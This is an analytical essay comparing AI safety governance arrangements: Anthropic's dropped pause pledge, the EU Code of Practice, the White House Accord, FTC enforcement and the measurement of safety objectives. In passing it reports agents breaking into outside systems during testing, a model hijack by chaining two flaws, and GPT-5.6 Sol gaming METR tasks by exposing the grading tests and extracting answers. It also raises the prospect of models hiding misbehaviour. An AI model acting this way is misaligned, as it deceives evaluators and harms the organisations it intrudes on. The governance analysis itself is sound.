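Suppose a rival has released a free model that gives novices real help with a known biological weapon, and OpenAI and Meta each then train an equally helpful model. OpenAI's model would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, because nothing comparable existed in 2021. Meta could argue that its model had not crossed Meta's threshold, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Both companies would be following their own policies. The European carmakers at least used the same laboratory test and the same unit for emissions.

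METR compared what companies had written but did not check what they did. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). That paper proposes independent reviews of compliance and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which had contributors from more than two dozen organisations, also argues for outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices.

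A reviewer with access to a company's systems could check who can copy its model weights, which Wang and colleagues could not do from public documents. This check would show whether the company had kept the promise, but not whether it restricted access because of the promise. A company that had recently suffered a break-in, for example, would probably have tightened its rules anyway.

### Six ratings by one author

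*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assessed how well voluntary commitments are designed to hold companies to account, instead of counting what companies had published. It rates the White House and Seoul commitments and some companies' own safety policies as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria from political theory. The table shows these ratings beside those for a conventional regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices that use AI.

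| Criterion | Question | Voluntary commitments | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do people bound by decisions get public reasons they could reasonably accept? | Failing | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent body see what companies do, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failing | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt a system? | Strained | Strong |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Failing | Adequate |
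| Subsidiarity | Do decisions happen at the level that can handle them? | Strained | Adequate |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement still work if one part fails? | Failing | Strained |

Rost acknowledges that these are one person's judgements. Rost also developed the framework and runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. Rost describes two of the ratings for voluntary commitments as uncertain. Another analyst could reasonably lower the corrigibility rating to failing, or decide that subsidiarity does not apply to private promises.

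The rating for accountability may be slightly harsh. Rost writes that no outside body can impose consequences on the companies, but the FTC might be able to. Some developers have also let government institutes test their models, so not all the information comes from the companies. Even so, the commitments would still rate far below the FDA on accountability, because the FDA can order recalls.

The ratings are low mostly because the commitments are voluntary. An arrangement without a regulator will do badly on questions about what the regulator can do. Rost rated the design of the arrangements, so the ratings would be much the same even if every company had kept every promise. They are better evidence of what might happen if a company decided to drop a promise.

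### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety procedures fell behind its models, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In December 2025, METR still counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

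Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry list on its own, but it has promised to stay in line with the list if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The policy also includes a published roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months.

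Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

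Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models, and would rely instead on arguments that seemed reasonable to Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic, defended the change on the grounds that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

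That defence is fair to Anthropic but not very reassuring about voluntary policies. The post admits that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Legislators who saw the pledge as a reason not to pass a law would have been relying on something Anthropic could withdraw at will.

The pledge was also time-inconsistent. Anthropic changed it before having to choose between pausing and going ahead without the promised safeguards. That is more honest than breaking it, but it means nobody will find out whether the company would have paused.

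The argument about competition is stronger than the critics' reply suggests, because one company's pause might do little to slow the others. But it is a better argument for an agreement among several developers than for leaving each to its own judgement, and it does not justify letting a company alone decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic also claims that the old policy changed what the company did. To meet its own standard for biological and chemical weapons, it developed better filters for dangerous content and put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. This account comes closer to showing an effect than a disclosure score does, because it describes how the policy worked, by requiring staff to finish the safeguards before the company could release a model. But it is the company's own account, and the company had other reasons to build the filters, since a developer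 whose model helped with an attack would face lawsuits and lose customers.

Anthropic kept revising the policy. Its published list of versions, which includes marked-up copies of the changes, shows that versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 took effect on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026. That makes four versions in about three months, while New Zealand's ministers and governors revised their agreement about once every two years. Frequent revision may be sensible when models change this fast, and the marked-up copies make the changes easy to follow. But an outsider checking whether Anthropic has kept its promises must first work out which promises applied at the time.

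### If someone else had to agree

If the pledge to pause had been part of an agreement with a government, Anthropic would have had to present its reasons for dropping it to officials before 24 February, and the old wording would have stayed in force until they answered. In return for dropping the pledge, the government could have required outside experts to review every risk report. Version 3.0 requires such review only in certain circumstances, which did not apply to Anthropic's models at the time. The government could also have approached Anthropic's competitors about a joint commitment and proposed a law if they refused.

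The need for consent prevents only changes that the other party dislikes, so how much it would have achieved here depends on the government. In February 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military uses of its models, and might well have been happy to see the pledge go. In New Zealand in 1990, the new government itself wanted more time to reach the inflation target.

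A stricter government that refused to change the thresholds might have caused a different problem. If they really were too ambiguous to apply, the parties would have argued at length about whether a model had crossed one. An agreement that is hard to change needs objectives that the parties can measure, or they will be stuck with their early mistakes.

The FDA separates small changes from large ones by letting makers of AI medical devices agree with it in advance on which changes they may make after approval. Any other change needs a new review. Rost suggests something similar for frontier developers. Under such an agreement, Anthropic could have replaced an outdated biology test without asking anyone, but would have needed consent to remove the pledge to pause. If the agreement also made requests and answers public, even a government that approved every request would have had to explain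 its decisions to the legislature.

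## The agreements in force in 2026: the EU Code of Practice and the White House Accord

Anthropic has also signed two safety texts that it cannot rewrite on its own. In 2025 it signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, commitments that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. In September 2026 it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that is not backed by a statute. OpenAI and Google signed both. The Code is much stricter than the Accord, but it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, which an agreed objective should specify.

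### How the EU wrote its Code

The AI Act required the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage industry codes. Drafting began in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led the working groups and wrote the text, and more than 1,000 companies, academics, rights holders and campaigners commented. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts. One of the experts, Markus Anderljung, had co-written *From Principles to Rules*, the paper on how specific AI regulation should be.

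After three drafts, the Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives then judged it adequate.

This was closer to consultation than to bargaining. No company had a veto or could get its own terms, and industry lobbyists complained that one draft would commit signatories to guidance and templates that the AI Office had not yet written. But developers had some leverage, because a voluntary code that none of them signed would have been of little use to the Commission. The Commission also had leverage, since it could have written common rules itself if the experts had failed to finish by August 2025.

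Companies agreed to the Code by signing it, and could sign its three chapters separately. The transparency and copyright chapters cover general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any chapter, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

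Meta is still bound by the Act despite refusing to sign the Code. A company that hasn't signed must show the AI Office in another way that it meets the same legal duties. Britain's medicines scheme gives drug companies a similar choice between a voluntary agreement and a statutory levy.

### What a developer promises in the safety chapter

A signatory first writes a safety framework for the whole company. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers of danger, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimates when they will. The company must also explain which tiers it would accept, with a margin for error.

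The company then applies the framework to each model and sends the AI Office a report, normally before release. If the risk is unacceptable under the framework, the company has to reduce it, or else hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

Suppose a developer's second tier for cyberattacks covers models that can break into a small company's network without human help, and its third covers models that can do the same to a well-defended bank. A new model reaches the second tier. The framework allows this if the developer checks customers' identities and monitors their use, so the developer reports its test results and explains why these safeguards are enough.

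The AI Office can question that reasoning, but it cannot cite an agreed limit because the Code sets no common number for acceptable risk. Another developer could put the bank in its second tier and release a more dangerous model while following its own framework just as closely. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness.

The Code improves on Seoul in other respects. Developers must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator responds to a public call. They must also report serious incidents quickly, within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days of a death.

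The Code is public, but much of what companies write under it is not. Companies send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries only as far as these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public therefore can't always see what a developer decided on the questions the Code requires it to settle.

Companies have to review their frameworks at least once a year and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They have to tell the AI Office what changed and why, but don't need its consent. If a company removed a pledge to pause from its framework, as Anthropic once did from its policy, the AI Office would learn of the change and could object that the new framework no longer satisfied the Act. This gives the AI Office less power than a co-signatory would have, but much more than the public had when Anthropic changed its policy.

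The Act is vaguer about revising the Code itself. The AI Office is to encourage review and adaptation "as appropriate", particularly as technical standards emerge. Once European standards bodies publish a suitable standard, companies will be able to follow that instead of the Code. A standards committee may therefore write the Code's successor without asking the signatories to agree to it.

### The law behind the Code

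Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. The AI Office promised that during that year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Its mildest step is to request documents. It must state its legal basis and purpose, what it wants and by when, and the fines for a false or misleading answer. It may hold informal talks with the developer first. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model. It can then order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

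Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a request for information, so it does not always have to prove that a model is dangerous, which is harder than showing that the company missed a deadline for handing over documents.

It also helped that the EU passed the AI Act before developers signed the Code. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company accepts an agreement to avoid a law, and the threat of that law may fade once the company has signed. But a developer that signs the Code and then neglects it still faces the Act, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

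The threat still depends on whether the Commission is willing to use its powers against some of the world's largest companies, most of them American. Britain changed its medicines scheme two years into a five-year term because of American tariffs. The United States could press the EU in the same way, and the Commission could give in by asking companies fewer questions, without changing the Code.

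### Washington's voluntary review and its private rulebook

The American arrangements have no such law behind them. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up the voluntary review of new models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order alongside Trump's earlier efforts to remove AI rules, including a December 2025 order against differing state laws.

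The 30-day review period is a maximum, so a developer planning a release on 1 September could give the government its model on 2 August or as late as 30 August. Two days might be enough to repeat some standard tests, but would rarely be enough to find a dangerous ability that the developer had missed. Even if the testers found one, the order would not let them stop the release.

The government decided to keep its framework for evaluating models private, though officials showed it to developers on 4 August. There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of such a document secret. Developers could train models on the exact test questions if these became public, and a detailed list of cyber tests might help attackers. But the government could have published the framework's thresholds, the evaluators' qualifications and the steps that follow a bad result without revealing any questions.

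Because the framework is secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether it contains agreed objectives at all. It could list results that developers accepted or describe how officials intend to test. Legislators who wanted to override it would first have to obtain a copy.

### One page in September

Trump signed the Accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with one executive from each of the six companies. He published it on his social media site on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

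Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. These should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
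3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

Only the first layer contains anything like an objective, which is that models should not hack into other systems. The other three describe how the company is organised. A company could have all four layers and still release a model that regularly leaves its authorised scope, as long as its staff, auditor and directors had each reviewed the issue.

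The White House Accord covers training, an advantage over the June order, which concerned models nearing release. The summer incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, and some of the organisations whose systems the models entered never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. An internal team could help with such incidents if the company gives it the authority to stop a test.

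The White House Accord's wording is weak. The companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks, argues that any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The firmer word "will" appears only in the promise that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

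This is slightly unfair, because the document also contains a promise. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* quotes the sentence, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The promise is vague and has no date.

CFIUS is a useful comparison because it negotiates safety terms with private companies and can enforce them. By law, its agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. A company accepts strict terms because it wants to complete a deal that the president could otherwise block. The American government has no general power to block the release of a model, so its negotiators had much less to offer or withhold.

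The Accord does badly on those tests. It does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them, as Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, complained in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. One developer might record every attempt by an agent to connect to an outside system, while another might record only successful break-ins. If 40 agents in 1,000 tried and two succeeded, the first would report a rate of 4% and the second 0.2%, and both could call their controls robust.

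The government did not choose a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Companies don't have to publish what their auditors find. No federal agency supervises the companies under the Accord, and there is no penalty for a breach, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

The National Law Review is nevertheless fairly positive about the auditors. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies all use independent testing, because managers should not be the only people judging whether their own controls work. This is a good reason to use auditors, but financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting standards that the company did not write, whereas under the Accord the companies are supposed to write the standards themselves.

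Their meetings could also get them into legal trouble. Crowell & Moring warns that competitors who meet to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The European carmakers needed clearance from the Commission's competition officials before their joint target could start. American developers would be wise to seek similar clearance, and public minutes would make it easier to tell a safety standard from an arrangement to keep out rivals.

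The Accord's revision procedure, "meet regularly," leaves out most of the important details. The published text sets no date for the first meeting, gives the government no vote, and has no rule for when five companies want a stricter standard and the sixth refuses. Trump signed the Accord, but none of its four layers assigns his government any task.

Some of the people involved regarded the text as unfinished. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the White House that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. The Hindustan Times reported that Trump compared it to a constitution, though constitutions normally include an amendment procedure.

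Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the companies. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

The Accord says it may "over time" make sense to codify the four layers, which could work as a mild threat. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. But the Accord does not link a company's failure to the bill's progress. Legislators could also treat the Accord as a reason to wait, and the companies would then have gained time by promising what the bill would have required.

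### The dates of December

The 3 December meeting turned parts of the September text into tasks with deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the details from the White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Whether the company names someone in charge |
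| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The auditor's name |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls on how models behave | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether it met, if the company reports it |

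This change is an improvement because companies can no longer put off appointing an auditor indefinitely. It took only 65 days from the signing, compared with nine months for New Zealand's first renegotiation. It also shows that the parties can revise the arrangement without a written procedure when both want to, though a procedure matters more when one of them doesn't.

Nearly all the dates are for setting things up, and none is for a completed audit, a published report or a measured change in how models behave. A company could keep every promise in the table by hiring a small firm on 30 December to examine one model, adopting a minimum standard that it already meets, and having three directors discuss the matter for an hour on 31 January. Nobody outside the company would then know whether its agents had become less likely to break into other companies' systems.

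The minimum standards are the most promising item because they could become a shared measure. If all six companies counted attempted break-ins the same way and published the rate, the government would have a baseline for a later target. But the White House called the standards "internal", and each company may write its own. It would also be difficult for six rivals to agree on a definition in less than two months, over the holidays.

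California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, but the Accord does not require companies to use it. This is also a problem, because a company can meet the deadline by picking a general consulting firm instead of an experienced testing organisation.

Officials and companies at the meeting also issued a joint reassurance about cryptography, repeating the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The reassurance may be correct, but officials who issued it with six developers may find it awkward to contradict one of them later. A separate testing institute would be better placed to assess the threat.

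Bank supervisors moved faster on the same danger. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS. It could make the deadline binding because it has legal authority over those banks. The possible victims of an attack therefore had a binding deadline before the American developers had even a voluntary one.

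### Could the FTC enforce the Accord?

The 2023 commitments could be enforced only through FTC action for deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the same may be true of the Accord. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the agency can enforce commitments like the Accord.

Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* sets out the FTC's three-part test for deception. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumer must be acting reasonably, and the matter must be important to the consumer's decision.

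Suppose a developer tells hospitals in March 2027 that an independent auditor monitors its models under the Accord, but it has never hired one. The case against the developer looks strong, since a hospital would reasonably believe the claim and might choose the developer because of it.

The FTC's case would be weaker if the developer had missed the December deadline and said nothing. The deadlines come from a White House statement, so the FTC would probably have to show that the developer had repeated the promise to its customers or misled them by staying silent. It would also have to show that the auditor mattered to those customers. It might matter to a business buying a model to fix software, but probably not to someone asking a chatbot for recipes.

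Vague wording would make a case harder here too. A company that "aimed" to hold a board meeting in January and held it in April can reply that it did intend to hold it in January. The September text would make a case harder still, because a company can honestly believe that it "should" have robust controls and never build them.

The remedy is also weak. For a first deception of this kind, the FTC generally cannot impose a fine. It can order the company to stop, and perhaps to keep records or accept outside assessments. If the company later breaks that order, the FTC can seek penalties of a little over $50,000 per violation. The agency's ability to recover money for consumers has been limited since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that one of its main legal powers did not allow this. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would fear the investigation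 and the bad publicity more than the order.

The FTC can also cancel such an order. In December 2025 it cancelled its final order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. The administration had told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review earlier investigations and orders for such burdens, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agency now takes less action over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about them.

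That approach could suit the Accord. A case about a missing auditor would concern a false statement, so the FTC would not need to decide whether a model was too dangerous. The approach would be of little use against a company that kept all its promises but still had poor safeguards.

The FTC's independence is also doubtful. By April 2026 only two of its five seats were filled, after Trump fired the Democratic commissioners and a Republican left for another post. *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (Lima-Strong, 2026) reports that both remaining commissioners told senators they would accept being fired by a future president. The chair, Andrew Ferguson, who also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, said at the same hearing that the FTC must not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator". It is unclear who at the FTC would resist if the White House wanted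 to protect a company that had signed the president's accord.

Ferguson has taken a firmer line since the summer's break-ins. He argued in September that a company is responsible for what its agents do, as the user of any other tool would be, and that "audit trails tell the real story". The FTC has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The agency will probably demand documents and testimony from executives, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

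The government may learn more about developers' safeguards from this investigation than from the Accord, because the companies have to answer. But the investigation also gives companies a reason to ask their auditors narrow questions, since a frank report could become evidence for the FTC or for the legal nonprofit that sued OpenAI, on the day the Accord came out, over the Hugging Face attack. Publishing a standard list of audit questions in advance would make it harder for companies to narrow them.

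### What the testing institutes have agreed

The government institutes in the United States and Britain have a third kind of arrangement with developers. In August 2024 the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In Wang and colleagues' audit, these agreements earned the two companies a point for sharing information.

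The government announced the agreements but did not publish their full text. Outsiders do not know how long before a release the testers get a model, whether they can test it without its safeguards, or whether either side can end the arrangement at will. These terms matter because a good result means much less after three days with a finished chatbot than after a month with a model whose refusals the developer has switched off.

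Some of the results are public. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer. An attacker who combined the flaws could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

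This is better evidence of a practical effect than there is for most of the commitments, because outsiders found a specific fault and the company fixed it. But the evidence is the company's own account of a case that reflected well on both parties. If a developer had ignored a serious warning and released the model anyway, neither side would have had much reason to publish it.

Britain has published more of its terms, in memorandums of understanding signed with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. Both are short and not legally binding. Much of the text is about using AI in public services and attracting investment, and neither memorandum sets a safety result for a model to achieve. A government that hopes a developer will open a larger office in London may also be reluctant to publish test results that embarrass the developer.

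Both institutes changed their priorities in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute also became the AI Security Institute, and the American one dropped "safety" from its title. A change in priorities would be a natural time to renegotiate what developers provide. Where an agreement's text is private, however, the public can learn of changes only from the parties' announcements and cannot compare the old terms with the new ones.

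### The same break-in under each arrangement

None of these arrangements has all five features of an agreed objective.

| Feature | EU Code | Government's review framework, August 2026 | White House Accord, with December dates | Institutes' testing agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written result that both sides accept | Mostly procedures; each company sets its own risk limits | Unknown | Models should not hack; otherwise procedures | Access for testers, not a safety result |
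| Published | Yes, but company documents only in part | No | Yes; audits need not be | British memoranda yes; American agreements not in full |
| Dated | Yes, including company reviews | Shown to companies on 4 August | Yes, for setting up controls | Yes, but the agreements set no dated safety target |
| Known revision procedure | For company documents; no fixed date in the Act for the Code | Unknown | Only a promise to meet | None public in the United States; none with a safety target in Britain |
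| Override with a stated procedure | Partial; standards can replace the Code | Unknown | None | None public |

The differences would matter most after an accident. Suppose that in March 2027 a developer's most capable released model breaks into a payroll company's computer systems and copies its records while doing a routine task for a customer. The developer has signed both the Code and the Accord, and sells the model in Europe and America.

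Under the Code, the developer has five days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach of this kind. The Office can demand the logs and any earlier tests in which the model did something similar. If the developer knew of the problem and the risk was unacceptable under its own framework, the Commission has a clear case. If the risk was acceptable under the framework, the Commission would have to argue that the framework itself did not comply with the Act, which would take longer and might end in court.

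Under the Accord, the internal team would investigate the break-in, and the auditor might review its work. The board committee would receive a report and make sure the company fixed the fault. If everyone did their job, this could work well and take less time than an investigation from Brussels. But the developer would have no duty under the Accord to tell the government, the payroll company or the other five signatories, whose models might have the same fault.

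The testing institutes could help find the cause if the developer asked them to, or if their private terms already covered models in use. Under New York's 72-hour rule, the state would probably receive a report before the one to Brussels was due. The payroll company might be the first to tell the White House, even though the president had signed a commitment that models would not do this.

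## Whether a safety objective can be measured

When inflation in Canada reached 8.1% in 2022, the Bank of Canada had to accept the figure because a separate statistics office had collected the prices. The office used much the same method every month, so people could also see inflation come back down. A price index can be useful for this without being perfect. New Zealand's government and central bank knew the flaws in their index in 1990, and the central bank built a second index to correct for them.

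Nobody publishes a comparable figure for AI safety. A government and a developer could use other measures, but each covers only part of the problem, and the developer usually has some influence over the result.

### Five candidates

A capability threshold can set the point where a developer needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic would reach its threshold for AI research when AI speeds up its work enough to fit two years of progress into one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems). In August 2026, the company reported that it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that, by October, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which could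 put Anthropic below or above the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The answer also depends on the period used for comparison. If a developer's test scores rose by 20 points last year and by 10 points in each earlier year, its pace has doubled. But if those earlier years were unusually slow and a normal gain would have been 13 points, the speed-up is only about 1.5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

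Success rates in dangerous-task evaluations look more like an inflation rate, because they depend on how the items measured are weighted. AI research is one of the abilities worth testing, because a model that could do it alone might improve faster than people could check it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. But agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The same agents would score 52% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 68% on one with four monitoring tasks for every coding task. A price index also depends on its weights, but the statistics office sets them from what households buy.

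Counts of unauthorised actions are closer to the harm itself, but they depend on how hard the developer looks. If agents leave their scope 100 times and the monitoring software catches 20% of cases, the developer reports 20. If the developer then halves the true number to 50 and improves the software to catch 80%, it reports 40, so its record appears to have become twice as bad. METR (2026) reasoned similarly about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic tools. METR found OpenAI's detection of such behaviour reassuring, and wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it.

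Tests of safeguards measure whether they withstand an attack. When the American testing institute combined two flaws to take over ChatGPT Agent, the attack worked about half the time until OpenAI fixed the flaws. The success rate of that attack then presumably fell to zero, but this is not evidence that the safeguards would stop attacks the institute had not tried. A low success rate can mean that the safeguards are strong or that the testers had too little time.

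Process steps, such as hiring auditors by the White House Accord's deadlines, are the easiest to verify, but a developer can complete all of them without making any model safer.

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure, which resembles a price index more than most do. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and called on other developers to do the same. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the training that makes it a useful assistant. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

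An outside body could calculate perplexity for every developer's models on the same unpublished text, much as a statistics office prices the same basket of goods. It would have to convert the results to a common unit, because developers divide text into different pieces. But perplexity measures ability and leaves out what later training adds, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how often they act outside their authorised scope. Perplexity therefore could not serve as the safety objective, though tracking it over time might help to decide when to reopen one.

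### What happened to METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon shows how even a careful measure can fail. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A simple curve of this kind is

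chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon becomes hard to measure when a model can do most of the longest tasks. If it completes 80% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is 64 hours when k is 1 and 256 hours when k is ½. The two curves predict success rates of 98% and 94% on one-hour tasks, so a few faulty tasks could determine which curve fits better. On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

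METR's time horizon estimates have wide ranges. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) warned in January that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% better than another. For the next model, Opus 4.6, Understanding AI reported a range of 5 to 66 hours.

People also found faults in this coding benchmark after about a year of wide use. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If an agreement had required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 10 hours, the correction could have exempted a model measured at 11 hours by lowering its horizon to 8.8. In November, an outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), pointed out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR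 took human times from successful attempts and treated them as exact. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a more basic problem. In some runs it exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task had ruled out. For example, it hid code in an early submission to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

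| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

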